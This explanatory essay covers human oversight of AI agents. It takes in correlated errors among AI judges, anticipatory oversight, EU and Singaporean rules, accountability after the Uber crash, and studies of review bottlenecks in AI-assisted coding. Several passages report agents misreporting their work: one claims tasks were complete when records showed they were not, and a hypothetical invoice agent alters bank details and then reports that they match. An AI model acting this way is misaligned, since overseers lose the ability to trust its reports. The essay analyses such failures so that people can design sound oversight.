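Choosing a different model as the checker may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even a different type of AI judge tended to be wrong where language models were wrong, although the researchers tested only two judges of that type and couldn't identify the cause.

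These studies tested judges of text, not agents checking a handoff, so the correlations may differ at the shop. They still weaken the proposal to let agents vote on whether work is complete, especially if the majority earns a reward, because agents that share a misconception would be rewarded for agreeing. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn against relying on too few underlying models.

A carrier's scan is a better check than a second opinion because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the case. When there is no such record, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. The shop could do this with past refunds that experienced employees have investigated.

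### Setting the terms before the agent acts

Even a chain with no errors at any handoff can produce a result that nobody wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It declines meetings when the time is taken or the topic seems minor, and each refusal is reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. The head considers supervising students an important part of her job and would object if she saw the pattern.

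Contract-first decomposition could easily miss this problem, because each refusal passes its own check. Approving every refusal would defeat the purpose of the agent, and a later review needs a standard to compare the pattern with. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person to set out that standard before the agent starts. They call this *anticipatory oversight*, and the document it produces has four kinds of content. For the shop's refund agent, these might be:

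- **Purposes:** settle complaints about faulty goods fairly and within two days.
- **Limits:** pay no more than $100, and use only the records of the customer concerned.
- **Considerations:** give customers who write poor English the same benefit of the doubt as fluent ones.
- **Escalation triggers:** call a person if the evidence conflicts, or if refusals to any group of customers rise sharply.

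The considerations guide the agent when the rules don't settle a case. The last trigger responds to a pattern across many actions, while most stop conditions respond to one dangerous step. Something other than the agent should count the refusals, since the agent may see nothing wrong with them.

The person then inspects the agent's work and revises the document, often to add a value she didn't know she had left out. The head of the research group might never think to mention students until she sees how many the agent has turned away. For this to work, she has to be able to read the agent's records of both single decisions and weeks of work. Baum and colleagues point out that a million explanations are useless if no human can read them. Her revisions also have to change the agent's behaviour promptly.

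Their view of accountability is stricter than the usual one. A person whose role required her to guard against a harm owes the people affected an explanation if the agent causes it, even if she did everything properly. This doesn't mean she deserves blame, as she may have a good excuse. If the agent ignored adequate instructions because of a design fault, its provider is also fully answerable for the harm, but this doesn't reduce her accountability.

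This account covers one person overseeing one or more agents. Baum and colleagues leave for later work both agents that negotiate with each other and groups of people who share oversight. Tomašev and colleagues address long delegation chains, but mostly by checking one link at a time. A company that uses such a chain would need someone to inspect the combined result as well as each handoff.

Anticipatory oversight is also untested. Baum and colleagues present a philosophical argument and list basic practical questions that are still open, such as how people write these documents and how much work they can inspect before their attention fades. They acknowledge that the documents and scheduled reviews could make people appear to be in control when they are not.

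They also cite tests on working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported a task as complete when the system's records showed that it wasn't. From evidence like this, Baum and colleagues conclude that current systems don't appear to meet their conditions, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. This standard is demanding, but reasonable where the harm would be irreversible.

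The shop can run a low-risk trial. It could prepare a month of invented complaints in which the refusals fall unfairly on one group of customers, although each looks reasonable alone. One set of employees would review them with the written considerations and another without. If both sets miss the pattern, the written considerations haven't improved oversight, and before it lets the agent refuse anyone, the shop needs software that compares refusal rates between groups of customers.

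## Who answers for an agent: European and Singaporean rules

The shop's agent decides about refunds, but agents can also decide who gets a loan or a job interview. Governments have begun to regulate how people oversee them. The European Union has a binding law, but its oversight duties don't apply yet. Singapore has detailed voluntary guidance that companies can use now. Neither requires a company to name one person who answers for an agent.

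### The five abilities in Article 14

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern AI systems that it classes as *high-risk*. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Suppose an online lender uses an agent to approve loans of up to €2,000. The agent reads each application, checks the applicant's income and credit history, makes the decision and pays out the money. Article 14 lists five things the person overseeing it must be able to do:

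| Ability | What it could mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it judges irregular incomes badly, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
| Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Question a refusal even when the agent sounds certain |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell a low score caused by missed payments from one caused by missing data |
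| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Grant a loan the agent refused, or handle the case herself |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt it without leaving borrowers unsure whether their money is coming |

Oversight must also match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. An agent that pays out money on its own needs stronger oversight than one that drafts a recommendation. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so the lender could put a loan officer on the loop, provided she has all five abilities. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the only case where the article requires a human check before anyone acts on the result. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

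The power to reverse an output is of little use once the borrower has spent the money. A wrong refusal is also hard to put right if the applicant has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. To make this power useful, the lender has to delay some decisions, as the shop could delay refunds.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised a draft of the Act for putting little emphasis on the overseer's responsibilities. The criticism still applies, because the final version of Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but does not specify how often they should check or how many mistakes they should catch.

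### What the lender must provide

Article 14 mostly binds the provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the lender, the loan officer needs to know enough about lending to recognise a bad decision, and enough about the agent to know where it tends to go wrong. She also needs the authority to overrule or suspend the agent without the sales manager's approval.

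Support includes enough time to review the agent's decisions. If the agent decides 600 applications a day and a proper review takes six minutes, reviewing them all would take 60 hours, or eight people working seven and a half hours each. One officer could review 75 a day, so the lender would have to decide which ones she sees.

IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies often assume an organisational chart meets this duty. A chart shows who reports to whom, but a regulator would also need to know whether the relevant person can stop the agent.

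As the deployer, the lender must monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI to decide on their loans. If the lender has reason to think that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The law therefore sets a stop condition, but the lender still has to decide who judges when it has been met and who can suspend the agent outside working hours.

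A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the AI Act's general monitoring duty, so banking rules may shape a loan officer's daily work more than the AI Act does.

### When the duties apply, and to which agents

The Commission proposed postponing these duties in November 2025, and the EU adopted the change the following July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. So as of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26.

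The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. It did not change the duty to assign competent overseers. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the same wording from the amended Act.

The rules will cover a system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches its agent in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

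The lender still has some legal duties in the meantime. Under EU data protection law, a person refused a loan by a fully automated decision has the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision. The AI Act also requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, for ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. This duty was stronger before the July amendment, when companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough.

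Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* explains that they aren't necessarily high-risk. That depends mainly on their purpose. The high-risk rules cover an agent that assesses whether individuals can repay a loan, but probably not the shop's refund agent. They may not cover an agent that lends only to companies either, because the credit category applies to people. According to IAPP, "It is just a chatbot" won't persuade a regulator, and many companies have opinions about whether the high-risk rules apply to them but no written decision.

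The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies for the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and being on that list doesn't make an agent high-risk. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require certification by one of these organisations, so the loan agent's provider will assess its own compliance.

*Regulating AI Agents* questions whether the Act suits agents at all, because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is on sale. The paper's main example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. In Anthropic's offices, the business did much better with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A provider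 that based its oversight instructions on the results in its own offices would have misjudged the risk at the newspaper. Deployers therefore need to test oversight in their own workplaces, with their own customers.

### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore's main document is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The country's digital minister launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026 as guidance that would keep changing, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). By June, IMDA had published a revised version after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents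 do. Because the framework is voluntary, a borrower's claim against the lender would depend on other law.

In the framework, one company may develop an agent's model, another the platform and a third the finished application, which the deployer then puts to use. The deployer stays accountable for the agent's actions, so IMDA advises it to set out the other parties' obligations in contracts and to ask what the agent can do and how it handles data. If a supplier can't provide logs or limited credentials, the deployer should consider another supplier or give the agent less access.

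IMDA also suggests how to divide the work inside a company. Senior leaders decide what the agent may be used for and how problems are escalated. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, and security teams set its basic protections and try to break them. The people who use the agent attend training, follow company policy and report faults. The company should tell them what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for.

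The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits users set for themselves. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For a complicated plan, letting the person edit it may be more productive than asking for a yes or no. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason. IMDA also recommends auditing whether the approvals work, using measures such as how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

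As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A loan officer who can approve loans of up to €1,000 shouldn't be able to set up an agent that approves loans of €2,000.

IMDA is less strict about who is responsible for an agent. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying an agent to a department helps trace its actions back to their source, but someone in the department still has to decide when to stop the agent.

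In one of the framework's case studies, the accounting firm PwC in Singapore has an agent system that drafts reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system is suitable for its purpose and makes sure humans oversee it. Other teams advise on risk and handle the software, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. Similarly, agents at Bank of Singapore draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from but cannot make decisions. The loan agent is a harder case because it makes decisions and pays out money.

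The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes human oversight one of ten principles for managing agents. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, it recommends human decisions at set points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can also review work in batches or use AI to help them. It says developers should make agents able to pause and ask a person, and deployers should choose which oversight methods to combine. If agents pass work between organisations, whoever runs the coordinating system should oversee the whole chain. The Consensus is a statement by researchers, companies and officials and has no legal force.

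### Checks before a financial agent acts

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's bank regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for AI agents in finance. "Runtime" means that the checks happen while the agent is working. According to the law firm WongPartnership, SAFR addresses how to authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in a person and what to record about each decision.

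Financial agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*, so the checks have to come before the action. Fintech News Singapore lists approving credit applications among the intended uses. When the loan agent proposes to lend €1,500, software would compare the proposal with the agent's mandate, then allow it, block it or send it to a loan officer, and record what happened. The US market access rule similarly makes brokers block bad orders before they reach an exchange, but unlike SAFR, it is binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what the authority expects from banks.

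### What the lender still has to decide

Applied to the loan agent, the two sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU rules, from December 2027 | Singapore's guidance, now |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be named | At least one person to oversee the agent | Nobody, though IMDA recommends allocating duties to leaders, teams and users |
| What they must be able to do | Understand, question, interpret, override and stop the agent | Approve or reject high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions |
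| What the lender must keep | The agent's logs, for at least six months | Under SAFR, a record of each decision |
| What stays undefined | How many decisions one person can oversee, how fast a stop must work and how many errors she should catch | Which loans are high-stakes, and who decides when teams disagree |

Refusals are the easiest decisions to neglect because they move no money, so a checkpoint based on payments would miss them. A €2,000 limit protects the lender from paying out too much, but it doesn't protect an applicant the agent wrongly turns away. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB includes rejected loans among the decisions that may need human judgement. If the agent refuses 30% of its 600 daily applications, reviewing each refusal for six minutes would take 18 hours of staff time a day,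 which is expensive but possible. The lender could also give refused applicants a quick way to reach a loan officer, though those who don't expect to win may not use it.

The rules also leave open who inside the lender answers for a harmful decision. EU law places its duties on the company, and the overseers it requires may be junior employees who can override the decision on one loan but can't change the agent's limits. An *owner*, as the term has been used so far, can change those limits.

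### One name instead of a team

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends named owners for five decisions: what the agent is for, how much authority it gets, whether its risks are acceptable, how people supervise its important actions, and whether to approve major changes. The owners can be different people, but one of them, the deployment owner, remains accountable for what the agent does in the workflow.

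A single accountable owner has clear advantages over a team. If the agent's refusals double overnight, a warning sent to a team may go unanswered, as Knight Capital's emails did, whereas a single owner knows the problem is hers. She also has a reason to insist on better monitoring before launch, since she will have to explain any failure. A regulator or an applicant's lawyer can ask her why the agent had the power it did, and the company can't avoid the question by saying that each department approved only its own part.

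A single person responsible for the agent may not understand lending, software and law, and she will sometimes be asleep or on holiday. If her bonus depends on the number of loans, she has a reason to keep a faulty agent running. The lender can deal with these problems by giving her specialist advisers and a deputy, and by letting any employee halt the agent, as in the shop's stop procedure. Many people can then contribute to a decision while it remains clear whose decision it was.

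A greater danger is that the lender names an owner mainly so that it has someone to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish would call such an owner a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human version protects the system at the person's expense. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light indicated that a valve had been signalled to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. It was stuck open and leaking reactor coolant. The operators made mistakes, but the control panel had misled them.

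The fatal crash of an Uber test car is a harder case, because the person who took the blame did have a way to prevent the death. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software reclassified her several times and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it failed to predict her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second at that point, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take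 over. But the car didn't alert Vasquez when the wait began. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to prevent the crash.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one in late 2017. Its managers could check on operators by watching in-car video, but rarely did. The company had no dedicated safety manager at the time.

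In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez, the only person convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea only partly fits Vasquez. She could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her job, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible. But she didn't choose the one-second wait, the smaller crew or the lack of checks on operators, and no one who did was convicted. She clearly had two of the five abilities in Article 14, since she could override the car and stop it, but Uber had done much less to help her avoid relying on it too much. A stop button is therefore weak evidence of meaningful oversight if the company leaves one person to watch a system that rarely needs intervention.

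The crash supports naming an owner more senior than the operator. A safety manager with the power to ground the cars could have questioned the decision to remove the second crew member, and would have had to explain it afterwards. Naming Vasquez as the owner would have achieved nothing, because she couldn't change how Uber ran its tests.

The lender can apply the same test to its head of lending before making her the owner of the loan agent. She should be able to suspend the agent, lower its limit or refuse to launch it without asking permission. She also needs to see its refusals and errors, and to have enough staff to review them. She deserves blame if she has these powers and fails to use them. Naming her as owner when she lacks them is worse than naming nobody, because the executives who do have the power can then blame her.

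### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can protect bad systems. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, while others required that people be able to overrule the software or that their involvement be meaningful.

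Green first reviews evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They often follow bad advice from software, and when they overrule it, they frequently make the decision worse. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial later showed the same weakness. Green then argues that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems look acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an unfair algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official misses an error, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

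He would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. If people can't oversee the algorithm well enough, the agency would have to find another safeguard or do without it.

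One possible reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act never relies on oversight alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been applied. This answers part of the objection, but a provider may still be tempted to warn customers about a weakness instead of fixing it. Regulators could ask for evidence that customers' staff notice the weakness when it appears.

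Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people do more in automated systems than correct errors. A person can explain a decision, treat the applicant with respect or slow the process down. Someone refused a loan may value a conversation with an employee who listens, even if the decision stays the same. But these benefits don't make the decision more accurate. Crootof and her colleagues also warn against adding a person without deciding what that person should do.

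Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and wants institutions to plan for it. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he borrows principles such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons from democratic government, which doesn't assume that officials are wise or honest. The lender can use collective decisions and still have one owner, though the two seem to conflict. A panel could decide whether the agent is safe enough to launch, because there is time to disagree then, and the owner could decide whether to stop it at nine in the evening.

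Green wrote about governments, and his demand for public approval is harder to apply to a private lender because its customers can't vote on its software. His demand for evidence applies equally to companies. Pan similarly thinks banks should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. A checkpoint that catches nothing wastes money as well as giving false comfort. Pan's company sells technology to businesses that build agents, so he has an interest in fewer checkpoints, but measuring them could also show that a bank needs more.

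Before the EU's rules apply, the lender could get this evidence by mixing old applications that the agent decided wrongly into a loan officer's normal work and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects few of them even with enough time and training, the lender shouldn't present her review as protection for applicants. It should let the agent decide only the applications it handles reliably and have people decide the rest.

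## Renamed supervision and redesigned work: two studies of programmers' output

The lender could respond to new oversight rules by relabelling, which means changing job titles but not the jobs. It could call its loan officers "agent directors" or, to use Microsoft's term, "orchestrators". They would still open every application, with the same six minutes, the same screen and the same power to overrule one decision at a time.

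Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a similar shortcut, in which organisations keep their existing workflows and declare a nearby employee in charge of the agent. They studied researchers who test agents in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she knows the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and can control what it may do, none of which a new title provides.

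### Why relabelling looks like redesign

Relabelling often comes with real changes. A company buys an agent, trains its staff and installs a dashboard, and more work passes through the process. A manager can see all of this but can't easily see what a reviewer looks at before approving something, or for how long.

Published descriptions of agents have a similar gap. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers. The tools an agent could use were clear in 40, and the records of its activity in 37. Only six made clear where a check came before an important action, and only four described a checker that was clearly independent of the agent. One person classified the documents, and the systems may have undocumented controls. Even so, a company that relies on such documents will learn much more about an agent's capabilities than about who can stop it.

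Relabelling leaves the company paying for the agent as well as for the same hours of checking. A greater danger is that managers believe they have delegated the work and cut staff or increase the volume of work, which leaves less time for each check. The new title also makes it easier to blame the reviewer, because a "director" sounds like someone who controls the whole process.

### A company that doubled its output

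In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026.

The developers who adopted AI early were already unusually productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed.

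The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI, which they estimate multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The announcement made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more.

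The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The developers were therefore producing more code, although the study can't show how useful it was.

Quality didn't suddenly collapse either, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But people reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

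Review changed the most. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table uses the study's percentages to estimate what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had before the target.

| Type of human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
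| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little attention to spare for the extra work, although some may have read a pull request carefully before approving it without comment.

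Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the merged pull requests that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first recorded change. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

The company redesigned part of its process. AI reviewers now examine most changes, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. But the people who still reviewed code did much the same job, with about twice as many pull requests. The target measured only output, and the new review arrangements seem to have developed as the volume grew.

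He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Companies would also need to know how many faults their AI reviewers miss, which the study didn't measure.

### More code but few extra releases

Merging a change doesn't necessarily give customers anything new. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effects of AI on more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to *releases*, the numbered versions of a program that they publish. Many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

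Coding activity, measured in *commits* (sets of code changes that a developer records together), rose by 180% among developers who used all three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Releases rose by only 30%.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 30% leaves out agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate those agents' contribution to releases. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still much more than releases.

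The table shows how the gains shrink at each stage. The middle column gives results from a model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete data.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Agents working alongside the developer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
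| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with other work, such as human review. Suppose the earlier output grows by a factor of *A* while the amount of other work stays the same. The next stage then grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 reflects how much each stage depends on the one before. The power of −3 comes from an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. As *A* becomes extremely large, the first term shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Autocomplete's predicted gain of 54% in files changed is already close to that limit.

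The model is consistent with review being a bottleneck, but it can't prove it. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on review, and they describe the model as highly stylised. Several other explanations could account for part of the gap:

- **Longer code.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. This could inflate the first row of the table, but it doesn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.
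- **Larger releases.** Developers may put more changes into each release, so twice as much work needn't produce twice as many releases.
- **Delay.** Releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, and the estimates cover only weeks 21 to 30. The eventual gain could be larger.
- **Busy periods.** People may adopt a new tool when they are about to do more work anyway. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool that doesn't use AI, still made about 23% more commits months later, although Docker itself may have helped.
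- **Too little demand.** New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total early use of new apps didn't rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Faster review won't help if few people want the product.

More direct evidence about review comes from the company that doubled its output, where AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same developer in the same month. Review was therefore a bottleneck there, but the company still merged twice as much because many changes bypassed review. Review probably explains some of the gap on GitHub too, though nobody has shown that it explains most of the gap.

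A company should find its own bottleneck before giving an agent more work. Demirer's advice, quoted by MIT Sloan, is to "look at where people are spending too much of their time". If reviewers are already overloaded, an agent that produces drafts faster will make their queue longer.

### A test for real redesign

A company can test whether it has redesigned a job by checking six features of the work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists four requirements for overseeing a running agent: the agent needs a clear boundary on its authority, there must be a checkpoint before any risky action, the checker needs an independent basis for judgment, and a failed check has to stop the action. Passi and Singh add a fifth, that reviewers need dedicated time, training and staff. The sixth is measuring the result, and the two studies of programmers show why that is necessary.

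| Feature | Relabelled | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Unit signed off | Every output, as before | A result, batch or exception that a person can check properly |
| Evidence | The agent's summary | Records the agent can't alter, available before the action takes effect |
| Power to stop | The reviewer can reject one item | The reviewer can halt the agent, and a failed check blocks the action |
| Permissions | The agent has the reviewer's full access | Other systems reject actions outside the agent's scope |
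| Time | Review is squeezed in around other work | The company sets aside enough hours for the expected cases |
| Measured result | Number of items processed | Errors that get through, and staff time per correct result |

The number of features that change doesn't measure improvement. A company that moves from approving each item to approving whole batches, but changes nothing else, may have less oversight than before. Someone who signs off 100 payments after reading one summary is responsible for more, with worse evidence. The unit of approval should grow only when better evidence and tighter permissions justify it.

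It can be hard to choose good evidence for judging an agent's work. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer passed the test only because that fly was close to the average. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have approved a method that could fail on the next group.

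A complete log can be too long to check. In another example from Passi and Singh, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about where US presidents were born.

It is often better to check a small piece of evidence that would reveal a likely fault. When an agent analysed how flies walk, a researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. The two lines should move in opposite directions, so he could see at a glance if something was badly wrong. But the plot could still look normal if every label was off by one video frame, so quick checks still need occasional closer ones to back them up.

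The company should test the six features in practice. A manager can pick ten recent approvals and ask the reviewers to show what they saw and how long they had. The manager can also ask a reviewer to halt the agent, without warning the technical team beforehand. If the reviewer has to find an engineer first, she doesn't have the power to stop the agent, even if her job description says she does.

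### Two versions of an invoice team

Suppose five clerks process 400 supplier invoices a day at five minutes per invoice, or about 33 hours of work. Their company introduces an agent that reads the invoices, enters the details and prepares the payments.

In the relabelled version, the clerks become "invoice orchestrators". They open every invoice to check what the agent entered, which still takes about five minutes. The company has bought an agent that saves no staff time. If managers assume that the agent does most of the work and double the volume, the clerks will have less than three minutes for each invoice, even if they do nothing else all day.

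In the redesigned version, separate software compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Matching invoices under $1,000 go into a batch that the bank pays only after a clerk releases it in the afternoon. Everything else goes to a clerk as an exception.

| Feature | Relabelled team | Redesigned team |
|---|---|---|
| Unit signed off | Each invoice | Each exception, and one daily batch |
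| Evidence | The agent's summary and the invoice | The original invoice, the order and the delivery record |
| Power to stop | Reject one payment | Reject a payment, freeze the batch or suspend the agent |
| Permissions | The agent uses a clerk's login | The agent can prepare payments but can't send them or change bank details |
| Time | Five minutes per invoice, or less if volume rises | About 16 hours a day, set aside for exceptions and samples |
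| Measured result | Invoices processed | Wrong, duplicate and late payments, and staff hours |

The 16-hour estimate is based on 60 exceptions a day at 12 minutes each, a random sample of 40 matching invoices at five minutes each, and half an hour to review the batch. This is less than half the original time. But if more than about 147 invoices a day became exceptions, the new process would take longer than the old one. The clerks should therefore spend some of the saved time finding out why invoices don't match, for example whether one supplier always leaves out the order number.

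The difference between the teams matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a criminal sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but gives a new bank account. In the relabelled team, the agent uses the clerk's login to update the supplier's record, then reports that the bank details match. They match only because the agent has just changed them, but a busy clerk may well approve the payment.

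In the redesigned team, the agent can't change the record and the payment system rejects the unfamiliar account. The invoice goes to a clerk, who calls the supplier on a number the company already had. These checks protect the money even if the agent classifies the invoice as genuine.

The redesigned process can still fail. If the agent copies the amount from the purchase order instead of reading the invoice, the records will match even when the supplier has charged a different price. This is why the clerk opens the original invoices in the sample. An inflated price in the purchase order would pass every check, so another person needs to approve large orders before they reach the supplier.

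The company should also compare its payments with suppliers' monthly statements, which can reveal missed and duplicate payments without relying on the agent. If the redesign saves 17 hours a day but lets more bad payments through, the company has to weigh those losses against the time saved.

### When a new title can help

A new title may be a useful first step if the company then makes the changes it implies. Clerks who hear that they are now responsible for exceptions may find it easier to ask for training or the power to freeze a batch. Managers can also learn from the title that a job needs different skills. These effects are plausible, but neither study of programmers tested them.

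Redesign also takes time. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI took about nine months of use to double programmers' output. Someone who judged the invoice team after two weeks might conclude that its work had only been relabelled, when the team was still learning where the agent fails.

Close supervision is often right during that period. If the clerks check every invoice and record what they correct, they learn which errors are common and which payments need a lower limit. If they check 2,000 invoices and find no wrong payments, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true error rate is about 1.5 in 1,000. But this assumes that the clerks catch every error, so the company should also plant some known errors to test whether they do. It should keep supervising closely until the trial has covered a busy month-end and some new suppliers.

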